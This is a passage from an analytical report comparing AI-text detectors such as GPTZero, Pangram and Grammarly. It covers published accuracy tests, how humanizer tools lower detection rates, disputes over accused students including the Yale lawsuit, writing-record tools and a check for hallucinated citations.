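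Sentences also affect one another, but a 40-sentence essay has about a trillion possible subsets, far too many to test, so the feature has to approximate. It used to weigh each sentence against the whole document. Adam explains that this obscured most of the differences in long texts. The feature now weighs sentences only within each window.

Adam and colleagues tested Deep Scan on 100 documents by deleting the sentences it ranked highest, from the top 5% up to the top half, and found that the AI probability dropped. This is limited support for the rankings, because Deep Scan works partly by estimating the effect of such deletions, and the researchers concede that its choice of sentences may not be the best. GPTZero's *Understanding AI Detection Results with Deep Analysis*, written when the feature had another name, says that deleting a highlighted sentence won't always lower the score, since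 the score depends on the style and structure of the whole text. Adam suggests using the highlights to spot confident AI verdicts that rest on only a few sentences, which may be unstable.

The product also explains its highlights in words. Thomas's *Introducing Natural Language Explanations in Advanced Scan* lists "monotonous syntax" and run-on sentences among the signs of AI, and direct quotes and a personal tone among the signs of a human. Teachers, however, have long corrected run-on sentences in students' own work. The company found these traits by comparing human and AI texts, and a separate classifier using only them was right about 90% of the time. The explanations may therefore be plausible without being the reason for the verdict.

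### The company's own tests

For the main test, Adam and colleagues collected 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts in each of five domains. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast each generated a quarter of the AI texts. The researchers compared version 4.1b of GPTZero with two commercial rivals, Pangram and Originality, and four open-source detectors.

The paper's tables give detection rates and accuracy but not false-positive rates, which can be calculated from them. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, the false-positive rate is 100% plus the detection rate minus twice the accuracy. For GPTZero on scientific abstracts, this is 100 + 99.2 − 2 × 99.4, or 0.4%. Rounding can shift these results by about 0.1 percentage points. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

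| Domain | GPTZero | Pangram | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 99.2% / 0.4% | 87.2% / 0.0% | 95.1% / 2.1% |
| Creative writing | 97.4% / 0.0% | 96.0% / 0.0% | 92.1% / 0.5% |
| Essays | 99.7% / 0.1% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 99.2% / 0.2% |
| Reviews of academic papers | 99.7% / 0.0% | 97.2% / 0.0% | 98.3% / 5.3% |
| Product reviews | 98.3% / 0.0% | 88.8% / 0.0% | 82.6% / 1.8% |

Originality's figures for reviews of academic papers are the ones Adam and Cui published for the same version. The paper gives Originality's detection rate on these reviews as 94.9%, which looks like a mistake, since 94.9% is the share of Originality's flags that were correct.

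GPTZero and Pangram both wrongly flagged almost no human texts. GPTZero missed fewer AI texts, mainly among abstracts and product reviews. The two performed almost equally on essays, so schools have little reason to prefer either based on these results. The results also don't prove that either detector's false-positive rate is zero, since a detector with a true rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 1,000 human texts. The product reviews may also have favoured GPTZero, because Adam and Cui included texts as short as 250 characters in their tests and acknowledge that other detectors set higher minimums.

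Two of the open-source detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, are more sophisticated versions of the perplexity method. With false positives capped at 1%, they detected at most 42% of AI essays and less than 5% of AI abstracts and reviews. These results make GPTZero's change of method look sensible, although both detectors used old language models to measure how predictable text is, and newer models might have improved their results.

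The test in other languages used 1,100 human and 1,100 AI texts in 24 languages. GPTZero caught 97.6% of the AI texts, Pangram 94.9% and Originality 97.9%. But Originality also flagged about 15% of the human texts, while the other two flagged almost none. The test averaged 46 human texts per language, too few to show whether GPTZero is safe to use in any particular one.

The widest gap was on 1,000 AI texts that software had reworded. GPTZero caught 93.5%, Originality 57.3% and Pangram 49.7%. But GPTZero had trained on output from the rewording services used in the test, an advantage its rivals may not have had. Thomas's *Detecting AI-Humanized Text* attributes the same 93.5% to version 3.15b, so the figure may come from an older detector than the one in the main test. When Adam and Cui ran a similar test with newer versions, GPTZero caught 91.8% and Pangram 68.1%, which roughly halved the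 gap between the two.

Adam and Cui also tested Grammarly's own detector. Across four of the five domains, excluding abstracts, it wrongly flagged an average of 0.08% of human texts, the same rate as GPTZero's version 4.3b. But it caught only 76.5% of the AI texts, compared with GPTZero's 99.6%, and only 11% of the reworded ones. If these figures are right, GPTZero could give Grammarly far better detection without wrongly flagging more human texts.

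All of these tests probably overstate GPTZero's accuracy somewhat. The company chose the texts, wrote the prompts for the AI ones and took the human ones from its own database, though it says it left out those it had trained on. Adam and colleagues themselves warn that results on text resembling the training data are "overly optimistic". The three experimental versions reached an AUC of about 96% on their internal test set, which deliberately includes unfamiliar material. The finished detector reached 99.9% in all five domains, but the experimental versions may have been weaker detectors.

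It is also hard to tell exactly what the researchers tested, because an appendix describes different and mostly smaller test sets, with AI text from much older models. The appendix is probably left over from an earlier draft. The researchers acknowledge that vendors may pick tests that suit them, and call for a public benchmark that is regularly updated for new language models.

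## What tests by outsiders found, 2025 to mid-2026

GPTZero finished well behind its rival Pangram in a benchmark that Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas published in August 2025. GPTZero disputes the result. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*, Jabarian recalled that he had looked at detector companies' websites before testing their products. The companies claimed 99% success, he said, and a buyer could not check this without a benchmark.

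### The Chicago audit

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human texts in six genres. Half are excerpts from novels, and none are student essays, which limits what schools can conclude from the audit. For every human text, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote one on the same topic and of about the same length, for a total of 7,968 AI texts.

In the first test, the researchers set each detector's threshold separately for each genre, choosing the one that maximised the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. They chose it on the same texts they then scored, so the results slightly overstate every detector's accuracy. Each cell below gives the false-positive rate, then the range of miss rates across the four AI models.

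| Genre (human texts) | Average length | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (200) | 80 words | 2.4% / 0.5–5.0% | 0.5% / 0–0.5% |
| Restaurant reviews (100) | 133 words | 1.0% / 2.0–7.0% | 0.8% / 0–2.0% |
| Blog posts (200) | 199 words | 0.5% / 0–4.5% | 0% / 0–1.0% |
| News articles (300) | 460 words | 1.0% / 0–1.7% | 0.1% / 0–0.3% |
| Résumés (192) | 790 words | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
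| Novel excerpts (1,000) | 967 words | 0.5% / 0–3.2% | 0% / 0% |

GPTZero and Pangram both did worst on reviews, the shortest texts. On passages under 50 words, GPTZero missed about 9% of the AI texts and Pangram about 2%. Originality did not score some of these passages.

With a fixed threshold of 0.5 throughout, the results were closer. GPTZero missed an average of 1.4% of AI texts and Pangram missed 1.9%, but GPTZero flagged 14 of the 1,992 human texts and Pangram flagged none.

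The gap between the detectors was much wider when Jabarian and Imas put every AI text through StealthGPT, a commercial "humanizer" that rewords text. Across all the reworded texts, GPTZero missed about 56% and Pangram about 1%. StealthGPT's rewrites were not always usable. One added "a recent court loss" to a news story about a failed vote in the North Dakota Senate.

GPTZero was also the most expensive of the three commercial detectors, at 5.7 cents per AI text caught, compared with 4.2 cents for Originality and 2.3 cents for Pangram.

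### The policy cap

Jabarian and Imas's main comparison follows their own advice to fix the highest tolerable false-positive rate first. They call this limit, *x*, a *policy cap*, and each detector gets the lowest threshold that respects it:

τ(*x*) = min{τ : Pr[*s* ≥ τ | human] ≤ *x*}

The table gives each detector's miss rate at that threshold, as a range across the four AI models.

| Detector | Misses with a 0.5% cap | Misses with a 1% cap |
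|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap on false positives without losing much detection. GPTZero missed 100% of the AI texts under the cap because of the 14 human texts it flagged. Most of those must have received GPTZero's highest score, as most of the AI texts did. Any threshold that caught AI texts therefore also flagged about 0.7% of the human ones, so GPTZero could meet the cap only by flagging nothing.

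GPTZero would have met the cap while missing at most 3% of AI texts if it had made five fewer false positives. With only 14 errors, its true false-positive rate could plausibly have been between 0.4% and 1.2%. So the audit is good evidence that Pangram was the safer detector in mid-2025, but it doesn't show that GPTZero was useless to anyone with a strict limit on false positives.

### GPTZero's reply

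GPTZero replied that the researchers had used the wrong field of its output. Its software returns several numbers for each document, and Jabarian and Imas used the average of the sentence scores, according to an appendix to the audit. GPTZero says customers should use the class probabilities, which the network estimates for the whole document, and complains that the researchers never contacted it. The company seems right that they used the wrong field, since sentence scores serve a different purpose.

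GPTZero then ran its December 2025 version on the same texts, using the label its customers see. That version caught 99.3% of the AI texts and flagged one human text (0.05%) as AI. By GPTZero's count, Pangram caught 98.9% and also flagged one human text.

The rerun is decent evidence that the newer version could meet the 0.5% cap. One error in 1,992 texts makes a true rate above 0.3% unlikely, at least for texts like these. But the rerun changed both the field and the detector version, so it can't show that the wrong field caused the poor result in August. Running the old version with the right field would have settled that. The August scores suggest that the field mattered less than GPTZero implies. Nearly all were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and an average can only be that extreme if most of a document's sentences got similar scores. A whole-document score would probably have agreed with most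 of those averages.

The comparison with Pangram is even weaker. Pangram's results appear to date from the original 2025 run. If so, GPTZero compared its new detector with a rival's old one. GPTZero says it had not explicitly trained on the test texts, though it does train on collections from the same genres. It did not rerun the humanized texts, on which it had done worst. In its own account of the audit, Pangram repeats the August finding that its detector "dominates the other detectors across all thresholds".

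In a later test, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words. The passages were written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of them as AI-written, while Originality flagged 19. The writers were all established, so these false positive rates may not carry over to students. Epoch AI also tested 297 texts that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a short prompt. GPTZero missed 2 of these and Pangram missed none.

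Epoch AI also showed each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. GPTZero missed 11% of these pieces and Pangram missed 10%. Both missed about a quarter of the scientific writing. Any student could do this with a chatbot and a few samples of their earlier work, without using a humanizer.

### RAID and Grammarly's first place

Neither the Chicago audit nor Epoch AI's test included Grammarly's detector. Its main outside credential is RAID (Robust AI Detector), a benchmark from the University of Pennsylvania. According to Penn Engineering, RAID contains more than 10 million documents, including recipes, news articles and blog posts. The AI texts come from 11 language models, and many have been altered to fool detectors. Developers run their own detectors on a set of test texts and submit the results to a public leaderboard. One measure is the detection rate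 at a false-positive rate of 1%, which works like a policy cap.

Grammarly (2026) announced in February that its detector ranked first for quality on RAID, in a test of more than 670,000 texts. *Grammarly AI Detector Review 2026*, a software company's blog post, gives the score as 99.91%. Leaderboard rankings change, and different detectors can rank first on different measures. Trinka (2026), which sells a rival writing assistant, announced in July that its own detector ranked first on RAID for academic text.

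A high rank on RAID is less impressive than it sounds. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, notes that every language model and kind of writing in the test set also appears in the rest of RAID. A developer can therefore train a detector on examples very like the test. Pangram and Leidos, the two best teams in that competition, had already reached 99.3% on unaltered texts by January 2025. RAID's language models are also old now, and GPTZero says that the benchmark has only fully human and fully AI texts, not the edited prose that Grammarly's customers produce.

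Grammarly's detector did far worse in other tests. GPTZero's researchers found that it caught 76.5% of AI texts, and according to the same blog post, it missed all nine AI samples that Pangram tried. Both testers are competitors, and nine samples are very few. Even so, if misses were independent, a detector that catches 76.5% of AI texts would miss nine in a row only about twice in a million tries. The tests must have used very different texts or different versions of the detector.

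*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, used new texts generated by three recent models because RAID's AI texts were old. GPTZero and Pangram caught all of the new texts and flagged none of 200 human texts from RAID. By then, both detectors were nearly perfect on purely human and purely AI text.

### Text that people wrote and AI polished

The results are much less clear-cut for text polished with AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports that scientists write on one another's papers. Some conferences let reviewers polish their prose with a chatbot but forbid them from using it to write the review.

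The researchers started from 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier. They asked language models to improve the grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the content, and discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original. On the harder of their two test sets, with newer models and more varied prompts, the detectors classified the polished reviews as follows:

| | AI | Mixed | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
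| GPTZero | 3.4% | 86.1% | 10.5% |
| Pangram | 3.1% | 22.2% | 74.7% |

GPTZero is designed to label polished text "Mixed", and it did so for most of these reviews. It would be better than Pangram for enforcing a total ban on AI, since it would catch nearly 90% of polished reviews, compared with only a quarter for Pangram. But it also labeled 1% of the untouched human reviews "AI", while Pangram flagged none.

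Where the rules allow polishing, an organiser could act only on "AI" verdicts, but would still wrongly accuse about 3% of the reviewers who had followed the rules. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025, so if everyone had polished their reviews, there would have been about 2,250 false accusations. Saha and colleagues conclude that no conference can currently enforce such a rule with detectors. They used only the three main labels, so they did not test whether GPTZero's separate "polished" tag would help.

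The risk to an honest reviewer also depends on the chatbot and the prompt. GPTZero labeled 1.3% of reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", but 9.2% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B, an open-weight Chinese model. When the prompt did not ask the chatbot to preserve the content, or came with the paper attached, the chatbot sometimes added new points. Pangram labeled around 20% of the reviews polished with such prompts as "AI", though the reviewers may have thought they were only fixing their English.

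Saha and colleagues put AI-polished reviews through Undetectable AI, a popular tool for disguising AI text, and the share that GPTZero labeled "AI" rose from 3% to 66%. The share that Pangram labeled "AI" barely changed.

In one small experiment, the researchers pasted 100 human reviews into Superhuman's Grammarly proofreader and accepted every suggestion. Pangram labeled 89 of the results "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". Ordinary Grammarly corrections therefore seem fairly unlikely to make Pangram label human writing "AI", although 100 reviews are too few to rule out a rate of up to 3%. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with GPTZero, which labels polished text "Mixed" far more often than Pangram does.

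*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, August 2026) reports much higher rates on abstracts of scholarly papers. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 abstracts to improve the prose. GPTZero flagged 38% of the rewrites of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 49% of those from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 64% and 80%. The researchers describe this as light editing that many guidelines allow, but their prompt also asked the model to make the text sound "more human-like" and to change at least something. Those instructions go well beyond correcting grammar, and many teachers would want to know about such rewriting.

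Neither detector flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015. GPTZero flagged 9% of the unedited recent ones, with rates from 1% in chemistry to 15% in political science and theology. Some of those authors had probably used AI, so the number of wrong flags is unknown. Both teams had access to Pangram's software through the company, which is common in this kind of research.

These studies provide little evidence about people writing in a second language, the group that fared worst with the 2023 detectors. Karr and colleagues did not test them separately. As a stand-in, Saha and colleagues used ordinary translation software to translate English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back. Pangram labeled about 1% or more of the results "AI" in every case. This test did not include GPTZero. GPTZero's claim to have fixed the problem for second-language writers who write directly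 in English still rests mainly on its own tests.

### What should count as AI text

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, set out seven competing definitions of AI text and tested detectors against most of them. They had 99 people write short texts in an editor that logged every keystroke and every request to a language model. On average, AI supplied half the words in each of the 362 texts they kept, and the text switched between human and AI writing about 23 times.

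The log records where each word came from, so the researchers could label the same texts under several definitions. The table gives the F1 score for each definition. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| What counts as AI text | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| A document with at least half its words from AI | 0.91 | 0.93 |
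| A sentence with at least half its words from AI | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| A passage whose word pairs don't occur in a reference set of human texts | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| An AI sentence that supplies a key idea or answers the task | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| An AI sentence that came from any request other than polishing | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The last two definitions are the closest to what many universities actually forbid, and the detectors did worst on them. This is hardly surprising. A sentence that a student wrote and a chatbot polished can look the same as one that the chatbot thought up, and the prompt that would distinguish them is not in the text. Better training can't recover information that isn't there. (The sentence scores are slightly unfair to GPTZero, which gives no verdict on some short sentences. The researchers counted these as errors.)

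At the document level, GPTZero had a false-positive rate of 11.5%, compared with Epoch AI's zero, but the two results may be compatible because the researchers classified documents as "human" if less than half the text was AI-generated. The paper's figures imply that GPTZero flagged 17 of 148 such documents, of which only 95 were written without AI. The other 53 contained some AI text, and the researchers counted a "Mixed" verdict as a flag, so all 17 "false positives" could be documents in which GPTZero correctly detected AI text.

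### Why the published figures conflict

The results for humanized text show how far apart tests of one product can be.

| Test | Humanizer | Texts | Share GPTZero missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Undetectable AI | Peer reviews | 13% |
| Jabarian and Imas | StealthGPT | Six genres | 56% |
| Karr and colleagues | Undetectable AI | Abstracts | 96% |

GPTZero's own test, with a newer version, had a miss rate of 8%. These numbers could all be correct, because both the detector and the humanizers changed between the tests. A rate is therefore soon of little use to a buyer without a version and a date. Karr and colleagues, for example, used version 11 of Undetectable AI on a setting for doctoral-level articles, and another version or setting might have been easier to detect.

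Length may also have affected the results. The humanized texts in Karr and colleagues' test averaged 229 words, while the peer reviews ran to about 350. The Chicago audit suggests that shorter texts are harder to classify, and Epoch AI avoided most of this difficulty by using passages of about 500 words.

Results can also depend on which score a study uses and where it sets the threshold. Karr and colleagues counted a text as AI if its score was at least 0.5. If they used GPTZero's probability for the AI class, a text that GPTZero labeled Mixed with high confidence would have counted as human. That could explain why GPTZero flagged fewer polished abstracts than Pangram, even though it labeled many more polished reviews as AI or Mixed in the other study. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also applied a fixed cut-off of 0.5 to the vendors'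 scores. It ranked Pangram first of seven detectors, with an average accuracy of 0.982, and GPTZero second, with 0.909. That gap is wider than the one Epoch AI found using the vendors' own verdicts.

How testers count GPTZero's "Mixed" label can change both its miss rate and its false-positive rate. Epoch AI counted "Mixed" as a miss when AI had written the whole text. Counting it as a catch would have lowered GPTZero's miss rate on imitated styles from 10.8% to 8.8%. In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, GPTZero's false-positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT was very low for "AI" labels. The rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "Mixed" labels and accepted lower-confidence verdicts.

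Finally, most of these tests use text whose origin is unusually clear. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the two leading detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on published journalism. Of 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI, GPTZero labeled 108 human, and it flagged as AI 10 of the 500 that Pangram had labeled human. The two disagreed on nearly 12% of the articles. If each had been accurate 98% of the time, as in the Chicago audit, they could have disagreed on at most 4%. At least one of them was therefore much less accurate on these articles than in the audit, but without a record of how the articles were written, nobody can tell which.

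## Beyond the verdict: writing records, citation checks and labels on web pages, 2024 to early 2026

A record of how the writer worked could settle disputes over students' essays as well as newspaper articles, and with an essay, one person bears the consequences of a mistake. GPTZero and Grammarly both came to sell other kinds of evidence alongside the verdict. Each offers a log of how a document was written, and GPTZero also checks whether the works cited in it exist. Much of the demand comes from disputes over wrong accusations.

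### Accused students

In September 2025, Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, lost marks on a piece about the music she listens to. Her teacher had sent her a screenshot from a detector that gave a 30.76% probability of AI use, according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). Taken at face value, that number means she probably hadn't used AI. The school district doesn't pay for detectors and advises its staff not to rely on them. Ostovitz's mother says the teacher stopped believing that Ostovitz had used AI after the two adults met in November. Ostovitz now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites any sentence they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment.

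Such disputes could be common. In a poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, more than 40% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they had used a detector in the previous school year.

GPTZero's customers include the school district of Shaker Heights, Ohio, which pays about $5,600 a year for 27 teachers to use it. Zi Shi, a student there whose first language is Mandarin, had an English assignment flagged as possibly AI-generated. His teacher suggested that Grammarly might have triggered the flag. Shi told NPR that he had written the assignment himself and used Grammarly only to clean it up.

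John Grady, who teaches at the same school, puts every essay through GPTZero and looks further if the score is above 50%. He opens the document's revision history to check the time spent and the number of edits. If both are very low, he talks to the student. Tian told NPR that teachers should use the product this way, as "a tool in the toolkit and not the final smoking gun". Grady estimates that about 75% of the students who did use AI admit it. That figure doesn't measure how often the flags are right, because it leaves out students who didn't use AI. Grady uses GPTZero only to choose which essays to look at, and gets most of his evidence from the revision history.

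### The Yale case

One of the best documented disputes over GPTZero's output began in spring 2024 at Yale's School of Management. Thierry Rignol, a French entrepreneur on the executive MBA programme, took a four-hour final exam that allowed books but not the internet or AI. He handed in 30 pages, while almost all of the other 71 students wrote fewer than 20. A teaching assistant found the length suspicious, and one of the professors then ran some of his answers through GPTZero.

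The professor reported that some essay answers scored high for likely AI generation and that at least one overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's answers to simple prompts, according to Judge Sarah Russell's later ruling, quoted in Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline*. The professor also noted that Rignol did relatively poorly on the question where AI would have helped least, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026).

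Together, these clues are weaker evidence than they seem. An answer that resembles ChatGPT's is also likely to score high on GPTZero, so the first two clues are nearly the same evidence. Correct answers to the same finance question will also overlap somewhat, whoever writes them. Rignol argued that detectors mistake the formal prose of second-language writers for AI text. Tests of the early 2023 detectors support this, but GPTZero says it had replaced the method tested by the time of the exam. None of the main published tests covers exam answers like his, so it is hard to say how reliable the scores were.

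Yale's Honor Committee wanted the original file of the exam that Rignol had submitted as a PDF. On 30 July 2024 an administrator asked him for "the word version", and Yale says it followed up several times in August. Rignol had written the exam in Apple Pages rather than Word, but the committee learned this only at his hearing on 8 November. He sent the Pages file an hour after the hearing. The committee asked him to return with his laptop that day, but he asked to do so the following week. That evening, the committee found that he had not been forthcoming, for which the penalty was a year's suspension. It did not rule on whether he had used AI.

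He appealed, and a deputy dean asked the committee to consider the AI charge itself. The committee found against him on that too, citing the similarities with ChatGPT's answers, and gave him an F, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension*.

Rignol sued in February 2025. He alleges breach of contract, discrimination and pressure to make a false confession, and claims that Yale's policies forbid the use of tools like GPTZero. On 5 May 2025, Russell refused to reinstate him while the case continued, because he had not shown that waiting would do him irreparable harm. She did not decide who wrote the exam. Yale asked her to dismiss the suit, and Rignol opposed that request in August, according to Law360's *Suspended Yale Student Defends Suit Over Cheating Claims* (2025). In November she paused the exchange of evidence while she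 considered Yale's request (Steele, *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*, 2025).

By August 2026 the suit, then on its third amended complaint, had grown to 13 counts and 125 docket entries and appeared to be far from trial. No court had decided whether GPTZero's scores were right or whether Yale was entitled to use them. During a hearing, one judge asked why a cooperative person would not simply have replied that he had used Pages.

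In a similar case that has gone further, the University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, in 2025 over a preliminary exam, based on a GPTZero flag and the judgement of faculty members. A state appeals court upheld the expulsion in February 2026 because the university had followed its own process, according to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026). If that was the reason, the court did not endorse the detector's accuracy.

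### What universities now allow

*Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) reports that UCLA and UC San Diego abandoned AI detectors in 2024, followed by the University of Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin University in Australia in January 2026. Waterloo cited the tools' unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusation. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (October 2026) reported that American universities were turning against detectors more broadly.

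Waterloo's decision concerned the detector sold by Turnitin, the plagiarism-checking company, so it isn't a judgement on GPTZero in particular. The case against detectors also relies heavily on old results. Aformeziem cites the Stanford study and the paper by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, which both tested products from early 2023. Recent detectors score better, which weakens that argument, though less so for second-language writers.

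Aformeziem's examples from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, are less dated because they are mostly about procedure. In July 2025 the office published four cases of students accused of misusing AI, and it decided three of them at least partly in the student's favour. Two of the cases involved problems that a more accurate detector would not have fixed. One university had treated a student's use of Google to find synonyms as an admission of paraphrasing with AI. Another had not shown a student the evidence before the hearing, and had dismissed the student's use of Grammarly without explanation, although the student believed the rules allowed it.

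By contrast, many other institutions now treat a detector's score as evidence in misconduct proceedings, and some set a threshold above which they may discipline the student, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*. A fixed threshold is risky because the detector keeps changing. The University of Kentucky warns its teachers that a detector's effectiveness can change in much less time than a semester, as new language models come out.

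University conduct officers have told a researcher named Chirikov that AI cases are replacing plagiarism cases and are "much more difficult to prove", the Miami Herald reports. An industry of lawyers has emerged to defend the accused. In a plagiarism case, the accuser can put the copied source next to the essay for anyone to compare. A detector's score can't be checked this way, so companies that sell detectors have good reason to look for evidence that people can check for themselves.

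### Writing records

A writing record is a log of how someone typed, pasted and revised a document. Google Docs already keeps one, down to the keystroke. In 2014 a programmer named James Somers worked out how to read it and built Draftback, a browser extension that makes the history easier to view. GPTZero's extension, originally called Origin, has a similar feature called Writing Replay, which shows the edits to a Google Doc as a time-lapse video. According to GPTZero, a teacher can jump to the parts with the most pastes, step from one edit to the next and export the report as a PDF.

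Typed text appears gradually in the replay, with its false starts and corrections, while a pasted paragraph appears all at once. The report also identifies bursts of writing and gives each contributor's share of the document as a percentage. GPTZero advertised that Origin could detect text pasted from an outside source such as ChatGPT. But an edit history shows only what appeared and when, so the judgement that a pasted paragraph came from AI probably depends on the ordinary detector, which is part of the same extension.

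Grammarly Authorship records more about where text comes from, but the writer has to switch it on first. Grammarly (2024) announced it in August 2024 and contrasted it with tools that "claim to detect AI-generated content via an algorithm". The company released a test version for Google Docs that autumn, too late for Rignol, who had taken his exam in the spring. It promised versions for Microsoft Word and Apple Pages by the end of the year.

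Authorship distinguishes text that the writer typed, text from an AI tool, text that the writer modified with AI, text pasted from known or unknown sources, and corrections by Grammarly or a spell checker. Its report colour-codes the whole document by these categories and gives the total writing time and number of sessions, according to MarTech Series' *Grammarly Launches Grammarly Authorship to Enable Transparency in Writing Assignments*. In a sample report in Grammarly's guide for instructors, a passage about renewable energy is labelled "AI-generated". The entry lists 51 words added and none changed, gives ChatGPT as the source and includes a ready-made citation for it.

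Authorship applies that label because the text came from ChatGPT's website, not because of how the passage reads, so stiff or formulaic writing won't trigger a false flag. The weakness is that text can reach a document in ways the software can't track. The answers below come from Grammarly's guidance for the test version and from Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025).

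| How the text got there | What Authorship recorded |
|---|---|
| The student typed their own words | Typed by a human |
| The student pasted it from ChatGPT's website | AI-generated, with the source |
| The student pasted it from a private browser window or a desktop program | Unknown source |
| Google's Gemini generated it inside the document | Unknown (December 2025) |
| The student typed it before switching Authorship on | Unknown |
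| The student retyped ChatGPT's answer by hand | Typed by a human (test version) |

"Unknown" therefore covers both a student's own early draft and a complete essay by Gemini. Plagiarism Today argues that the label "doesn't prove anything either way" and warns that readers of the report may not understand this. A teacher who sees a large "unknown" block may well take it as a sign of guilt.

Retyping is the more serious gap, because it produces a false certificate of human authorship. Grammarly said during the test period that it planned to build models to tell genuine typing from copying. In April 2025 it added AI and plagiarism flags to the reports of students on certain paid plans, partly to catch typed text that resembled AI writing. The flags are a sensible backstop, but they bring back the kind of algorithmic guess that Authorship was supposed to replace.

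Grammarly had also sold a tool to "humanise" AI text, which made the labels in its own reports sensitive. In November 2025, Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* criticised how Authorship treated humanised text. Within a week, a Superhuman representative replied that the company was changing how such text appeared in the report and was working on the labels for Gemini's text. By December, the company had recategorised humanised text, but the problem with the Gemini labels remained.

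### What a record can prove

A writing record that shows a paragraph being pasted from ChatGPT is strong evidence of where the paragraph came from. The student may still not have broken a rule, since an essay about chatbots might quote one. A record of steady typing is weaker evidence of honesty, and its value depends on how many students who cheat would fake one.

In the earlier example of a department with 100 AI essays among 1,000, a flagged essay had odds of 95 to 9 of being written by AI, or a probability of 91%. Suppose a flagged student then produces a record of three hours of typing and revising, and that 95% of honest students could do the same. If 20% of those who used AI could produce one, by retyping the chatbot's answer with a few deliberate changes, the probability of AI authorship falls only to 69%. If just 1% of them would do so, it falls to 10%. A record is thus most useful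 while few people expect to need one, because more cheats will have a reason to fake records if schools start demanding them.

Typing rhythm might expose some of the fakes, since someone copying from another screen may pause and revise less than someone composing. GPTZero's extension analyzes typing patterns. But some honest students draft on paper, dictate, or write in another program and paste the result, and their records would look suspicious too.

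A record also can't show where the ideas came from. A student who asks a chatbot for an argument and then writes it out in their own words will still leave a record of human typing. Dycke and colleagues found that detectors have the same difficulty.

Recording the writing process intrudes considerably on students' privacy. According to Grammarly's FAQ, Authorship collects the document's text, passages pasted from sites such as Wikipedia and ChatGPT, and the prompts the student gave ChatGPT. A replay can expose sentences that the writer deleted and never meant anyone to read. Students choose whether to share the report, though one facing an accusation may not feel free to refuse. St. John's University tells its instructors that they can open a report once the student has shared it to the course website.

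John Milliken, commenting on Aformeziem's article, objects that relying on detectors can leave students having to prove that they did not use AI. Writing records make this easier for students who have them, but they may also make it seem normal to ask for proof, which would leave students who never switched the software on worse off than before. Another commenter, Charles Knight, argues that notes and documentation cannot save the take-home essay, and that universities keep it because it is cheap. Knight may be too pessimistic about honest students, many of whom would be glad of the evidence, but he seems right that a determined cheat can get around any log.

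### Checking the references

GPTZero's other new product looks for *hallucinated citations*, references invented by an AI model to works that don't exist or are not as described. The company launched it as Hallucination Check in January 2025. An AI agent that GPTZero trained in-house searches online for each reference in a document and flags any it can't find. A person then has to decide why the reference is missing, because a real archival document or unpublished letter may not appear online.

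GPTZero separates honest slips from inventions by the type of error. One of its examples starts from a famous article on neural networks:

| Class | Reference |
|---|---|
| Real | Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, "Deep learning", *Nature*, 2015 |
| Flawed | The same article, with the title misspelt as "Deep leaning" |
| Hallucinated | Samuel LeCun Jackson, "Deep learning", *Science & Nature*, 2021 |

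People misspell titles, leave out page numbers and copy dead links. They rarely blend two sources into one or credit a real article to the wrong authors, whereas language models often do. GPTZero admits that the distinction between human and model errors is blurry, and a person still has to judge which kind a reference contains.

The company claims that the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but concedes that it raises more false alarms than the company's AI detector. A false alarm matters less here because anyone can check in a few minutes whether a reference exists, without having to trust GPTZero.

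### ICLR and NeurIPS

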